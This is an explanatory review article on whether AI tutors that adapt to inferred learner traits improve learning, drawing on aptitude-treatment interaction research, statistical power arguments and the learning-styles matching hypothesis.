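# Does adapting an AI tutor to inferred learner traits improve learning?

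## What it means to adapt teaching to a learner, and when it can pay

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches through conversation and exercises, with feedback and hints. Most recent ones run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A tutor is adaptive, or personalized, when what it does depends on something about the individual learner, so that two people studying the same topic can get different problems, explanations or tone. The idea goes back at least to around the year 90, when the Roman rhetorician Quintilian advised teachers to notice how their pupils' gifts differ. In *Adaptive E-Learning*, Shute and Towle (2003) quote this advice at the start of their case for software that adjusts to each learner's knowledge, abilities, personality and learning style.

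Language models have made this sort of adjustment easy. A developer can tell a tutor in one line of its instructions that the student is an introvert who likes pictures, and the explanations will change, but the student may not learn more as a result.

### Two tutors for one learner

For example, a fifteen-year-old learning to solve linear equations might work with two tutors. The profiling tutor has inferred from a few weeks of chat that the student prefers visual explanations and is anxious and introverted. The tracking tutor records how often the student solves each type of problem. According to this record, the student solves equations like 3x + 5 = 20 nearly every time but equations like 5 − 2x = 11 only about one time in five, and most of the errors come from losing the minus sign.

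The profiling tutor draws a balance scale, mentions that everybody makes mistakes and offers a choice of exercises. The tracking tutor sets more equations with a negative coefficient and moves on once the student gets them right. Researchers have worked on both designs. In *PATS*, Rooein, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe a tutor meant to detect personality from earlier chats and choose teaching strategies from a list. The list prescribes encouragement, structured direct instruction and reassurance that errors are normal for anxious learners, and encouragement and dialogues built around choices for introverted ones. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a tutor for a Python course that estimates how well a student has mastered the current module and chooses one of four difficulty levels for the next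 practice problem.

The profiling tutor adapts to traits, which are fairly stable characteristics of a person, such as a personality dimension, general reasoning ability or a supposed learning style. The tracking tutor adapts to a knowledge state, which is what a learner knows or can do in the subject now, and which changes as they learn. If the tracking tutor misjudges what a student knows, it can correct its estimate within minutes using the student's next few answers. Answers to algebra problems would not reveal that the profiling tutor had wrongly labelled a student an introvert. The profiling tutor would also use the same three labels in history lessons, so a mistake in them would affect teaching in both subjects.

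The border between traits and knowledge states is a bit blurred. Some people are anxious by disposition, but nearly anyone can be anxious the day before an exam. Tetzlaff, Schmiedek and Brod (2021), in *Developing Personalized Education*, point out that feelings shift from moment to moment, and a tutor that reacts to frustration mid-problem is responding to a passing mood, which is neither a trait nor a knowledge state. Chung and colleagues' model includes an estimate of how fast a student learns, which is close to a trait. Still, knowing that a student is introverted is clearly different from knowing that they lose minus signs.

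An AI tutor's information about a learner's traits can be measured or inferred. Rooein and colleagues had questionnaire results for 110 students, aged 16 to 21, from a high school in Verona where teachers had tried out a GPT-based tutor. The questionnaire had 44 items, each with a five-point scale, and the researchers counted a student as high on a personality dimension if the score was above 3. This is a crude measure, because students scoring 2.9 and 3.1 land in opposite groups. An inferred trait is a guess at what such a questionnaire would have shown, based on how someone writes or clicks. It can be wrong in all the ways the questionnaire can, and the inference can add errors of its own.

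### Aptitudes, treatments and outcomes

Research on fitting teaching to learners predates AI tutors by decades, and its broadest term is "aptitude". Snow (1976), in *Research on Aptitudes*, used the word, which usually means talent, for any characteristic of a person that predicts success under a given way of teaching. By this definition, which he had worked out with the psychologist Lee Cronbach, height is an aptitude for basketball, and a certain compulsiveness may be one for computer programming. Snow preferred "aptitude" to "trait" partly because "trait" implies permanence, whereas an aptitude may develop under teaching. For example, a student's grasp of negative numbers is an aptitude because it predicts how well the next algebra lesson will go, and it may change considerably within days.

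A treatment is one of the ways of teaching being compared, and an outcome is whatever researchers measure afterwards. In an experiment that Shute and Towle describe, more than 300 paid participants, mostly men between 18 and 28 with no training in electronics, worked through a computer tutor on electrical circuits. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two treatments, which were versions of the tutor that differed only in their feedback. One version stated the rule outright, for instance that the current before a resistor in a parallel circuit equals the current after it. The other named the relevant quantities and left the learner to work out how they were related. The aptitude was exploratory behavior, meaning the share of time a person spent on optional activities such as looking up definitions or taking measurements on the circuit. The outcome was a combined score on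 four tests after the tutoring. People who explored a lot learned more when they had to find the rule themselves, and people who explored little learned more when the tutor stated it.

Designers of adaptive tutors hope for this kind of result, but the computer recorded people's exploring while they were already working with their assigned version, which was too late to use it to choose a version for them. A tutor would need an earlier sign of who was going to explore.

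The choice of outcome also matters. Rüdian (2026), in *Personalization in Educational Data Mining and Learning Analytics*, reviewed a decade of papers from two conference series on educational data. He found 234 with a working form of personalization, but only 60 of those measured its effect on what learners knew or could do. Time on task, satisfaction and engagement did not count unless a study justified treating them as signs of learning, because a learner can be busy or content without learning more. With AI tutors, a student who solves a problem with a chatbot at hand may be showing the chatbot's ability rather than their own. A test taken without the tutor avoids this problem.

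Researchers usually report the result as an effect size, written d or g. This is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. In the trial by Chung and colleagues, students whose practice problems adapted to them scored about 3.5 points higher on the final exam than students with a fixed sequence. The standard deviation was about 23 points, so the effect size was 0.15. An effect of 0.10 would lift an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, if scores follow a bell curve.

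### When the best method depends on the learner

An aptitude-treatment interaction, or ATI, occurs when the difference in effect between two ways of teaching depends on a characteristic of the learner. Smith and Sechrest (1991), writing about psychotherapy in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, stressed that showing an ATI takes at least four data points, from two treatments each tried on two kinds of people. Suppose a study finds that anxious students learn more from a reassuring tutor than from a brisk one. This finding alone doesn't justify giving reassurance only to anxious students, because calm students might gain just as much from it, in which case the reassuring tutor would be better for both groups.

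If a method's benefit differs between learners, it can do so in two ways. In an ordinal interaction, the same method is better for everyone, but by different amounts, as when reassurance helps anxious students a lot and calm students a little. In a crossover interaction (called disordinal in older literature), one method is better for some learners and another for others, as when reassurance helps anxious students but calm students do better without it.

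Snow thought this distinction was unimportant for research. He argued that both patterns have the same theoretical meaning and that an ordinal interaction can also be useful in practice, depending on costs. The point about costs is fair when the better method is expensive. If it is an hour with a human teacher, a school has good reason to reserve it for the students who gain most from it. Cost matters much less for software, where a reassuring sentence costs about as much as a brisk one. When two methods cost the same, a tutor has reason to treat learners differently only if there is a crossover, meaning that each method is better for some of them.

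Whether a crossover shows up can depend on who took part in the study. Smith and Sechrest describe two therapies that work equally well when therapists have two years' experience, but one works better when they have four. The pattern looks ordinal, but if the trends continue down to complete beginners, the other therapy works better for them, which makes it a crossover. Similarly, a study of university students could miss a crossover that would appear among ten-year-olds.

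Every adaptive tutor depends on interactions between student and lesson. As Snow noted, anyone who prescribes different lessons for two students is suggesting that each does best with their own. The tracking tutor relies on the assumption that a student who keeps losing the minus sign gains more from another ten such equations than a student who has mastered them, which is hard to doubt. The profiling tutor relies on a less obvious assumption, such as that introverts gain more from a certain kind of lesson than other students do.

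### Why a good predictor can be useless

The standard argument about when such differences matter for a decision comes from *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Cronbach's (1957) presidential address to the American Psychological Association. Cronbach saw two camps in applied psychology working against each other. Experimenters searched for "the one best way", the treatment with the highest average result when everyone gets it. Testers took the treatment as given and searched for characteristics that predict who will do well under it. Teachers and colleges need to know which treatment a particular person should get, and neither approach can establish that.

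To answer it, Cronbach drew graphs of what he called payoff functions. The horizontal axis shows a learner characteristic, such as the score on a reasoning test, and the vertical axis shows how much people learn. Each teaching method has its own line, which is straight in his simplest examples. If high scorers learn more than low scorers under a method, its line slopes upward, and the steeper the slope, the more learning differs with the score.

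Suppose the lines for two methods, A and B, both rise steeply on the same graph, and A is above B at every score. The test then predicts success very well, but Cronbach concluded that this valid predictor is useless for choosing a method, and that everyone should get A. The test helps with the choice only if the lines cross within the range of scores that real people get. People on one side of the crossing should then get A and people on the other side should get B, which produces a higher overall average than either method alone.

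Cronbach gave general intelligence as an example of a characteristic that fails this way. Because an intelligence test predicts success in practically every subject, he thought it was probably the wrong test for dividing pupils between college-preparatory and other courses. That decision requires a measure of who will learn better from one curriculum than from the other, and in 1957 he thought no one had yet found one.

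The same objection applies to part of the support for trait-adaptive tutors. Rooein and colleagues, for instance, justify their scheme partly by citing research that personality traits correlate with learning approaches and outcomes. Such correlations describe the slope of one line, so they don't show whether the lines for two teaching methods cross.

Cronbach was optimistic that crossings were common. He cited an experiment by Wolfgang Böhm in Vienna, in which some children watched a film about a boy and his toy elephant at the zoo while matched groups read the text of the soundtrack. On average, both groups understood the story about equally well. But scores on a general mental test correlated 0.77 with what children learned from the film and only 0.30 with what they learned from the text. If scores were about equally spread out in both groups, the line relating test scores to learning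 was steeper for the film, and with equal averages the two lines must cross near the middle. Children with high test scores would then learn more from the film, and those with low scores would learn more from the text. Nobody could explain the result at the time. Cronbach acknowledged that his whole program assumed such interactions exist, but researchers later found few that they could reproduce.

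### What perfect matching is worth

We can calculate the benefit of adapting in a simple case with two types of learner. Suppose half of the students are anxious and half are calm, and the tutor identifies each student's type correctly. Method A is reassuring and method B is brisk. The common advantage, m, is how much better A is than B on average across the two types. The type-specific advantage, i, is how far A's advantage over B rises above m for anxious students and falls below it for calm students. So A beats B by m + i for anxious students and by m − i for calm students.

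Take the result of giving everyone B as the zero point. Giving everyone A raises the average by m. Matching means A for the anxious half and B for the calm half, and it raises the average by (m + i)/2, because only half of the students get the benefit of A. The gain from matching, compared with A for everyone, is therefore

(m + i)/2 − m = (i − m)/2

As long as m is positive, A is the best uniform method, meaning the single way of teaching with the highest average result when everyone gets it. A developer can use it without any information about individual learners, so adaptation is only worthwhile if it does better than giving A to everyone. The table gives two invented cases, in standard deviations.

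| | m = 0.10, i = 0.30 (crossover) | m = 0.30, i = 0.10 (ordinal) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of A for anxious students | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Benefit of A for calm students | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average if everyone gets A | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Average with matching | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Average with deliberate mismatching | −0.10 | 0.10 |
| Matching compared with A for everyone | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| Matching compared with mismatching | +0.30 | +0.10 |

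In the crossover case, perfect matching improves learning by 0.10 standard deviations. In the ordinal case it does harm, because calm students also learn more with reassurance and the matching rule withholds it from them. A designer could easily make this mistake by seeing that calm students benefit less from reassurance than anxious students do and concluding that calm students are better off without it.

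The two types differ by 0.60 in how much they benefit from A, which would be a large interaction, but even in this favorable case, adapting perfectly to it raises the average outcome by only 0.10. Anxious students would have got A anyway, so adapting changes the teaching only for calm students, who make up half the group and gain 0.20. If calm students were one learner in ten, the average gain would be 0.02.

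A developer could get the same 0.10 by improving method A by that amount for everyone. This would also raise m and leave less for matching to add. Cronbach anticipated this when he said that with every inch of progress in making one treatment work for all, "the tester must retreat a mile."

All of this assumes that the tutor never misjudges a learner and that learners stay the same type. Misjudgments shrink the gain. Tetzlaff (2022), in *Individualized Instruction*, warns that a characteristic measured only at the start can soon be out of date, and cites evidence that just reading a text on the subject can change which teaching method works best.

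### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

When someone reports that an adaptive tutor works, the first thing to check is what the researchers compared it with.

Many trials compare a whole tutor with no tutor, an ordinary class or some simpler form of help. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), for example, reports a trial run in May and June 2025 in UK secondary schools that used the mathematics platform Eedi. It compared written hints with live chat tutoring, either from a human tutor or from Google's LearnLM model under a human tutor's supervision. Such a trial can show that a tutor is worth having, but not that fitting the teaching to the individual made the difference, because the tutor also brings explanations, immediate feedback and perhaps more practice. Arguments for personalization often overlook this. Tetzlaff and colleagues cite as a key argument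 Benjamin Bloom's 1984 finding that one-to-one tutoring beat classroom teaching by up to two standard deviations, though later studies found a smaller gap. Bloom attributed the gap to a personal tutor's ability to assess the individual pupil and choose suitable tasks. He may have been right, but comparing tutoring with a classroom cannot separate the effect of that ability from the effects of everything else a tutor does.

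To isolate the effect of adaptation, researchers have to compare a tutor with the same tutor without the adaptation. Chung and colleagues did this with 770 students from ten high schools in Taipei. Everyone had the same course material and chatbot for five months. A random half got practice problems chosen to fit their estimated knowledge, and the rest got a fixed sequence from easy to hard. The groups differed by 0.15 standard deviations on a written exam taken without AI help, which is evidence about the effect of the adaptation itself.

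Even this design has a weakness, because the version without adaptation may not be the best uniform method. Students with adaptive problems got somewhat harder problems on average, so giving everyone harder problems might have worked as well. The researchers examined this possibility using an earlier pilot that assigned difficulty at random. They found no clear overall benefit from harder problems, but the analysis included only 28 students, too few to rule much out.

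Research on learning styles and personality often uses another design, which compares matched teaching, where learners get the method that is supposed to suit them, with mismatched teaching, where they get the method that is supposed to suit someone else. In the two-type model, the difference between these groups is i, whatever the value of m. A positive result is therefore good evidence of an interaction but poor evidence that anyone should adapt teaching to it. In the ordinal column of the table, matching beats mismatching by 0.10 but does worse than giving everyone A, also by 0.10. Readers can tell whether matching beats the best single method only if researchers report all four averages, one for each type under each method. Matching can also do worse than mismatching. Tetzlaff and colleagues mention a 2006 study by Kelly and Tangney in which students with low engagement learned more from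 material that did not fit their preferred learning style.

### What the case for trait adaptation has to show

For the profiling tutor to be a good idea, several things have to be true at once:

1. The best teaching method differs by trait. There has to be a crossover interaction, so that i is larger than m.
2. The tutor can infer the trait from what the learner writes or does, with few enough errors to leave some of the gain intact.
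3. The tutor changes its teaching accordingly. A label in a profile does nothing if the explanations come out much the same, or if they change in a way that has no bearing on the trait.
4. The result beats the best uniform method, preferably on an unassisted test.

A large, well-designed trial could establish the last of these premises directly, even if little were known about the other three. But if the trial failed to do so, researchers would not know from it whether the method, the inference or the execution was at fault, so each premise needs its own evidence.

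Another premise, often unstated, is that learners' preferences indicate what helps them. The profiling tutor's note that a student prefers visual explanations records what the student likes, and acting on it makes sense only if students tend to learn more from what they like. Developers make the same assumption when they steer a tutor by people's choices between pairs of responses, as in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), where simulated students have tastes such as wanting an analogy or a mental picture. Rooein and colleagues had teachers and language models judge which of two tutoring dialogues with a simulated pupil was better, but did not measure learning. Psychological research cited by Tetzlaff and colleagues gives some reason to doubt the assumption, since learners who chose their own tasks did not always pick the most appropriate ones.

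## Aptitude-treatment interactions: what the studies found

The case for a tutor that profiles learners rests on the premise that the best teaching method depends on the learner's traits. Psychologists tested this in real courses in the 1960s and 1970s, and some found crossover interactions.

### Independent and conforming students

Some of the strongest results came from George Domino, who sorted students with two scales from the California Psychological Inventory, a personality questionnaire. People who score high on "achievement via conformance" tend to do well when somebody else sets clear requirements, while those who score high on "achievement via independence" tend to do well when they direct their own work.

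*Interactive Effects of Achievement Orientation and Teaching Style on Academic Achievement* (Domino, 1970) reports an experiment with students from a university class of about 900. Domino picked the 50 students who most clearly combined high conformance with low independence, and the 50 who most clearly showed the opposite. He left out anyone with an SAT score below 550 or above 650, so the two groups were similar in ability. The students went into four sections of introductory psychology, all taught by the same instructor, who did not know how Domino had sorted them. The instructor taught two sections in a conforming style, with lectures, compulsory attendance and an emphasis on facts. The instructor taught the other two in an independent style, which emphasized ideas and active participation, and in these sections the examinations during the course did not count toward grades. Each style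 had one section of conforming students and one of independent students.

At the end of the semester, the 93 students who were left took a final examination with 200 multiple-choice questions. Their average scores were:

| | Conforming style | Independent style |
|---|---|---|
| Conforming students | 103.5 | 84.7 |
| Independent students | 89.6 | 98.2 |

These averages form a crossover, and the interaction was statistically significant. The same pattern appeared when three psychologists rated the students' essays for factual knowledge, but not when they rated them for original thinking. For original thinking, independent students averaged about 7 on a nine-point scale and conforming students between 4 and 5, whichever style they were taught in.

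Domino reported all four averages, so matching can be compared with the best uniform method, the conforming style. With equal numbers of both types of student, teaching everyone in the conforming style would give an average of about 96.6, and matching would give about 100.9. The gain is 4.3 points, or about 0.17 standard deviations. The gap between matched and mismatched students was 13.7 points, more than three times as large.

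Even this modest gain is uncertain. It comes entirely from the independent students, who scored 8.6 points higher with the independent style. There were only 45 of these students, and their scores varied widely, so chance could easily produce a difference of that size. Each combination of student and style was also a single class, so a few talkative students or an awkward timetable could have produced the apparent effect of matching. Domino used only students with extreme scores, about 11% of their class, and warned that the results might not hold for the rest.

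Another crossover involved anxiety. Dowaliby and Schumer (1973), in *Teacher-centered versus student-centered mode of college classroom instruction*, studied 69 students in two sections of an introductory psychology course. The teacher did most of the talking in one section and encouraged students to ask questions and contribute ideas in the other. Students who scored high on an anxiety questionnaire did better on the course examinations with the teacher-centered method, while low scorers did better with the student-centered one. Snow reports that Domino later found the same pattern in a college English course. This looks like a rule a tutor could follow, by explaining things to anxious students and drawing calm ones into discussion.

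### What happened when Peterson separated structure from participation

A teacher-centered class differs from a student-centered one in at least two ways. The teacher gives the lesson more structure, and the students take less part in it. Penelope Peterson varied these two features separately in a 1976 study that Snow describes in detail. One teacher taught a two-week unit on alienation to four high-school social studies classes, with 94 pupils in all. Peterson randomly assigned each class a different combination of high or low structure and high or low participation. She trained the teacher with videotaped models of the four styles, and observers checked that the lessons differed.

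In one result that supported Domino, independent pupils learned most when the teacher provided little structure and asked for little participation, while conforming pupils did best with high structure and low participation.

Neither anxiety nor verbal ability alone affected which teaching style worked best, but their combination had a large effect. Almost all of that effect came from the class with low structure and low participation. Able, anxious pupils and less able, calm pupils did far worse in that class than in the other three, while able, calm pupils and less able, anxious pupils did far better in it. Results were similar across the other three styles.

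A tutor that followed Dowaliby and Schumer's rule of giving structure to every anxious student would therefore have suited Peterson's able anxious pupils but not the less able ones. It would need to take ability into account as well as anxiety.

Snow could partly explain this pattern. He suggested that able, anxious pupils lose themselves in frantic shifts of attention unless someone tells them they are doing the right things. He found it less clear why less able, anxious pupils would do well with so little guidance, and guessed that they benefited from working inconspicuously. This is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the data, and a different result might have had an equally plausible explanation. Peterson also gave the same tests to 166 pupils in seven other classes, whose teachers taught as usual. The predictions from the experiment held in only some of those classes.

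### Interactions that depend on other interactions

Eighteen years after his optimistic address, Cronbach treated this kind of complication as a general problem in *Beyond the Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology* (1975). He compared the search for interactions to entering a hall of mirrors, because if the effect of a teaching method can depend on a trait, that dependence can itself vary with another trait, the subject, the teacher or the year.

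Suppose that anxious students in an algebra class learn 0.3 standard deviations more from a reassuring tutor than from a brisk one, and calm students learn 0.3 less. In a history class at the same school, the pattern is reversed. A researcher who studies only the algebra class will find a strong crossover and recommend reassurance for anxious students and briskness for calm ones. A tutor that follows this advice in history will give both groups the method that is worse for them. A researcher who pools the two classes will find no interaction, although each class has a large one. The rule could be made to depend on the subject, but someone would then have to check whether it holds for other teachers and age groups.

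A year-long study by Porteus, which Snow also describes, shows how this can happen. The same teacher taught economics and educational philosophy to 56 students at a private high school. Each course had a teacher-centered section and a student-centered one, and the students took three tests and an essay exam during the year. In economics, Domino's pattern appeared clearly only on the second test. In philosophy, it appeared faintly on the first test and then changed. The combined effect of ability and anxiety resembled the one Peterson found, but it was strongest at the start of the year in economics and at the end in philosophy.

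Snow thought the courses might explain this. Economics was harder and each lesson built on the last, so students felt the strain early, whereas in philosophy the difficulties emerged gradually. The teacher also felt obliged not to let students fail. After the first test he led more of the discussion in the student-centered sections, and later he gave extra evening help in economics, so the two methods became more alike during the year. With only 56 students, some of the shifts in results may have been due to chance.

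The best method can also depend on what a test measures. *Learning Processes and Learning Outcomes* (Shute, 1992) gives an example from the experiment on electrical circuits, in which one version of a computer tutor stated each rule and the other left learners to find it. The tests before the lessons included measures of associative learning skill, roughly how well someone forms links between new items. On later tests of factual knowledge, people with high associative skill did better if they had found the rules themselves, and people with low skill did better if the tutor had stated them.

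On tests of solving circuit problems, high-skill learners did better when the tutor had stated the rules, while low-skill learners did equally badly with both versions. The better version for high-skill learners therefore depended on the test. A course that teaches factual knowledge could gain from matching the version to the learner's skill, but one that teaches learners to solve circuit problems should state the rules to everyone.

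### The verdict of the field's founders

Cronbach and Snow spent years reviewing this research for their book *Aptitudes and Instructional Methods* (1977). They concluded that aptitude-treatment interactions exist, but Snow wrote in 1976 that "few are well understood and none are yet applicable to instructional practice." Cronbach and Snow recommended fewer short experiments and more long studies in real schools, testing only the most plausible interactions.

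The most consistent finding was that students with high general mental ability tend to do well when left to work things out themselves, while students with lower ability tend to do well with more instructional support. *The Utility of the Interaction of Aptitude with Instructional Support in Training* (Whitener, 1988) combined the results of education studies and found them consistent with such an interaction.

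This gives some support for adapting to a trait, but often the interaction isn't a crossover. Snow's impression was that able students frequently do well enough under any method, in which case everyone can have the extra support. One exception was an experiment by Gavriel Salomon, in which a film showed students how to scan a complicated painting by zooming in on one detail after another. The film helped students who noticed few details at the start, but those who were already good at this did better with plain practice. Scores on ability tests showed the same split, but in this experiment the simplest way to tell who needed the film was to check who could already do the task.

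Later reviewers were also discouraging. Jonassen (1982), in *Aptitude- versus content-treatment interactions*, judged that the research did not provide an adequate basis for prescribing adaptive lessons. Jonassen proposed fitting the method to the subject matter instead, partly because lessons that always accommodate learners may keep them from developing skills they lack. For instance, a conforming student who always gets structured lessons has little chance to practise working without that structure. Smith and Sechrest, writing about psychotherapy, warned that aptitude-treatment interactions may be "infrequent, undependable, and difficult to detect."

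Positive results continued to appear. *A Triarchic Analysis of an Aptitude-Treatment Interaction* reports an experiment with 199 high-school students, selected from 326 for their patterns of analytical, creative and practical ability. The effect of a course depended on whether it matched a student's pattern. Like Domino's study, this is evidence that an interaction exists among people chosen for their profiles, but not that matching beats the best single method used for everyone.

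The only interaction that replicates fairly well across subjects and age groups depends on the learner's prior knowledge of the subject, which is a state rather than a trait.

### Why interactions are hard to detect

The poor record might mean that useful interactions with traits are rare, or that most studies were too small to find them. A study's power is the probability that it will produce a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%.

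Suppose that in an experiment 100 learners use method A and 100 use method B, and that A is better by 0.4 standard deviations on average. The standard error of the estimated difference, meaning its typical error due to chance, is 2/√200, or about 0.14. For 80% power, the true effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or about 0.4, so 200 learners are just enough.

Now suppose the question is whether A helps anxious students more than calm ones, and each type makes up half of the group. The estimate of A's benefit for each type rests on only 100 people, so its standard error rises to 0.20. The interaction is the difference between these two estimates and contains the errors of both, so its standard error is about 0.28, twice that of the average effect. Halving a standard error takes four times as many people, so detecting a difference of 0.4 between the two benefits takes about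 800 learners. Detecting a difference of 0.2 takes about 3,200.

| What the study has to detect | Learners needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| An average benefit of 0.4 | about 200 |
| A difference of 0.4 between the benefits for two equal subgroups | about 800 |
| A difference of 0.2 between the benefits for two equal subgroups | about 3,200 |

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) explains the step from 200 to 3,200, which the statistician Andrew Gelman has popularized. The figure of 16 assumes that the interaction is half as large as the average effect, which is a reasonable guess in many fields but not always true. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* emphasizes that the required sample size depends on the interaction's shape. If method A raised anxious students' scores by 0.4 and lowered calm students' scores by 0.4, the benefits would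 differ by 0.8, and 200 learners would be enough. Strong, symmetrical crossovers like this are the most useful interactions for a tutor and the easiest to detect, so if they were common, researchers would probably have found more of them by now.

A study can find an interaction without showing a crossover, in which each group does better with a different method. Suppose the reassuring method raises anxious students' scores by 0.40 standard deviations and lowers calm students' scores by 0.20. About 350 learners are enough to detect that the two groups respond differently. Showing that calm students do worse with reassurance takes about 800 calm students, or 1,600 learners if half are calm.

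The classic studies were far smaller than this. A study of 93 learners, split evenly between two learner types and two teaching methods, has 80% power only if the benefit of one method over the other differs between the types by at least about 1.2 standard deviations. Cronbach and Snow advised about 100 learners per method, which gives the same power only for differences of at least about 0.8 standard deviations.

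Small studies also make the positive results less trustworthy. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018) considers a study with 80% power to detect an average effect, where the interaction is half as large. If researchers ran 1,000 such studies, about 110 would find a significant interaction, and about four of those would estimate it in the wrong direction. An estimate has to be large to reach significance in such a small study, so the significant estimates would be about 3.5 times too large on average. A designer who read only the studies with significant results would greatly overestimate the benefit of adaptation.

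Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists further reasons why small studies of interactions seem to succeed so often. Researchers may try several ways of dividing the participants and report the one that works. If they test ten unrelated traits that make no difference, the chance of at least one significant interaction is about 40%. Another common mistake is to conclude that anxious students benefit more than calm ones because only the anxious students' benefit is significant, without testing the difference itself. The two benefits could be 0.40 and 0.35, just on either side of the threshold for significance.

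### Could better statistics rescue the idea?

Edelsbrunner, Tetzlaff and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond linear regression*, defend the search for interactions. They accept that the findings so far are sparse, but argue that this is partly because of weak designs and unsuitable statistics. They name three problems besides small samples.

Ceiling effects occur when many learners score close to the maximum. If strong students score 19 out of 20 with either method, while weak students score 12 with the first and 8 with the second, the first method will seem to help only weak students. A harder test might have shown that it helps both groups equally. A ceiling can also hide a crossover, because strong students who learn more from the second method can't score much higher.

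Researchers also usually fit straight lines, although the real relation may be curved. Suppose one method works best for moderately anxious students and less well for very calm or very anxious ones. The best straight line through their scores could be flat, and the researcher would conclude that anxiety doesn't matter.

Most studies look at one trait at a time, but the effect of a teaching method may depend on a combination of traits, as with ability and anxiety in Peterson's classes. Studying combinations requires even larger samples. A study needs about 3,200 learners to find out whether an interaction between anxiety and method is 0.4 larger among able students than among others, and Peterson had 94 pupils. Even the profiling tutor's three labels (visual, anxious and introverted) divide students into eight groups.

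To show what other methods can do, Edelsbrunner and colleagues reanalyzed a study of 593 pupils in the fifth and sixth grades. The lessons were about designing fair experiments, in which only one thing changes at a time. Within each of 38 classes, a random half of the pupils got explicit training with demonstrations and guided practice, and the others explored on their own. The researchers asked whether the benefit of training depended on prior knowledge, reasoning ability or reading comprehension. They analyzed the same data in four ways:

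- The usual straight-line model gave one significant interaction. The benefit of training was 0.41 standard deviations for an average pupil, and 0.11 more for each standard deviation of reasoning ability. This was barely significant, with a p-value of 0.044 against the usual threshold of 0.05.
- A model that allows curves fitted best when all three characteristics affected the benefit. For example, reading comprehension helped trained pupils only up to a point.
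- A Bayesian model, which combines the data with the researchers' prior expectations, reduced the estimate for reasoning ability from 0.11 to 0.08. The article's text describes the other two interactions as clearly different from zero, but in its table the plausible range for all three includes zero.
- A model that sorts pupils into profiles found five kinds. Training had no visible effect on pupils who were low on everything or high on everything, but it helped the three groups in between.

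The researchers see this as an argument for using several methods together, and the later models probably did detect nonlinear relationships that linear models miss. But the disagreement shows how much a conclusion about interactions can depend on the choice of model, even in a study with several hundred pupils and a predicted power of more than 80%. More flexible models also give researchers more ways to mistake noise for a pattern, so researchers would have to confirm the five profiles in a new sample before anyone could rely on them.

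Even if all these interactions are real, training everyone is the sensible choice between these two lessons under either model. In the straight-line model, the benefit of training reaches zero only for a pupil 3.7 standard deviations below average in reasoning ability, about one pupil in 10,000. In the profile model, some groups showed no visible gain from training, but none clearly did better by exploring on their own. The interactions might still help someone design a third lesson for the pupils whom training did not help.

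The defense makes the many null results less conclusive. A study of 90 students can miss a small interaction, and a straight-line analysis can miss a curved one. Useful interactions with traits therefore remain possible, but the designer of a profiling tutor would need to know which trait to measure, where to divide learners on it, which method to use on each side of the line, and in which subjects this applies. The studies of independence and anxiety come closest to providing this, but their results changed with ability, the course and even the time of year.

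Edelsbrunner and colleagues expect schools to give everyone broadly the same lesson and keep adjusting it as each learner's needs change, rather than sort learners by fixed characteristics. The adjustments would use finer and more temporary information, such as whether a learner has mastered a specific piece of knowledge or is motivated at that moment.

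## Learning styles and the matching hypothesis

Learning styles are probably the most familiar way of sorting learners by a fixed trait. Many teachers believe that some pupils are visual learners, while others learn best by listening or working with their hands. The Australian Catholic University guide *Learning styles* cites a 2020 review by Newton and Salvi. Across the studies reviewed, 89% of about 15,000 educators believed in learning styles.

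The matching hypothesis is the claim that people learn more when teaching fits their learning style. If it is true, the profiling tutor is right to draw a balance scale for a student who prefers visual explanations. The hypothesis predicts a crossover, where diagrams work better for some students and spoken explanations work better for others, so researchers can test it much as Domino tested his two teaching styles.

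### Style, preference, ability and strategy

*Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel and colleagues, 2008) describes the idea of learning styles as the view that people differ in which way of teaching or studying works best for them. In this sense, a visual learner learns more from a diagram than from a spoken explanation of the same thing, and an auditory learner learns more from the spoken explanation.

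People often use the term more loosely to mean a preference, an ability or a study strategy. A preference is what someone likes or chooses. An ability is how well someone can do something, such as read a diagram, and a test with right and wrong answers can measure it. A study strategy is what someone does to learn, such as summarizing a chapter, and the same student may use different strategies for vocabulary and geometry. The student learning equations might enjoy diagrams, be poor at reading them and revise by rereading notes. None of this would show whether that student learns most from diagrams.

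Most style questionnaires ask people what they like or how they think they learn, so they mainly measure preferences. Some also include questions about other things. Pashler and colleagues mention a popular questionnaire for adults that asks whether their desks are usually messy. Kolb's Learning Styles Inventory asks whether people like to break things down into parts when they learn, which is a study strategy.

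Preferences may also depend on the topic and change over time, according to the University of Michigan's *Roundup on Research*. They don't reveal much about how people study, either. Scientific American's *The Problem with "Learning Styles"* describes a study of students who had filled in a style questionnaire and knew their results. Nearly 70% did not use study techniques that matched their style, and most visual learners did not rely heavily on visual strategies.

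### The schemes and the case for them

Pashler and colleagues cite a 2004 review that described 71 different schemes of learning styles. Two of them are especially common in educational software.

VARK sorts people by how they like to receive information: visual, auditory, read/write or kinesthetic (learning by doing). The Felder-Silverman model uses four scales. Active learners like to try things out, while reflective learners prefer to think them over. Sensing learners like practical material, and intuitive learners like theory. Visual learners prefer pictures, and verbal learners prefer words. Sequential learners want one step at a time, while global learners want the overall picture. Each learner gets one label per scale, which makes 16 possible groups.

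Nawarathne, Haddela and Kodagoda (2026) make a recent case for using these schemes in *Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence with Learning Style Models*. They reviewed 41 studies and argue that teaching everyone in the same format neglects real differences between students. They say that fitting the format to the student raises motivation and makes learning more efficient, and that this matters most in large online classes, where a teacher cannot attend to each person. Older software could only match students to material prepared in advance, but a language model can produce a new version on request. They therefore propose infographics for visual learners, narrated explanations for auditory learners, written summaries for students who like to read, and simulations for kinesthetic learners.

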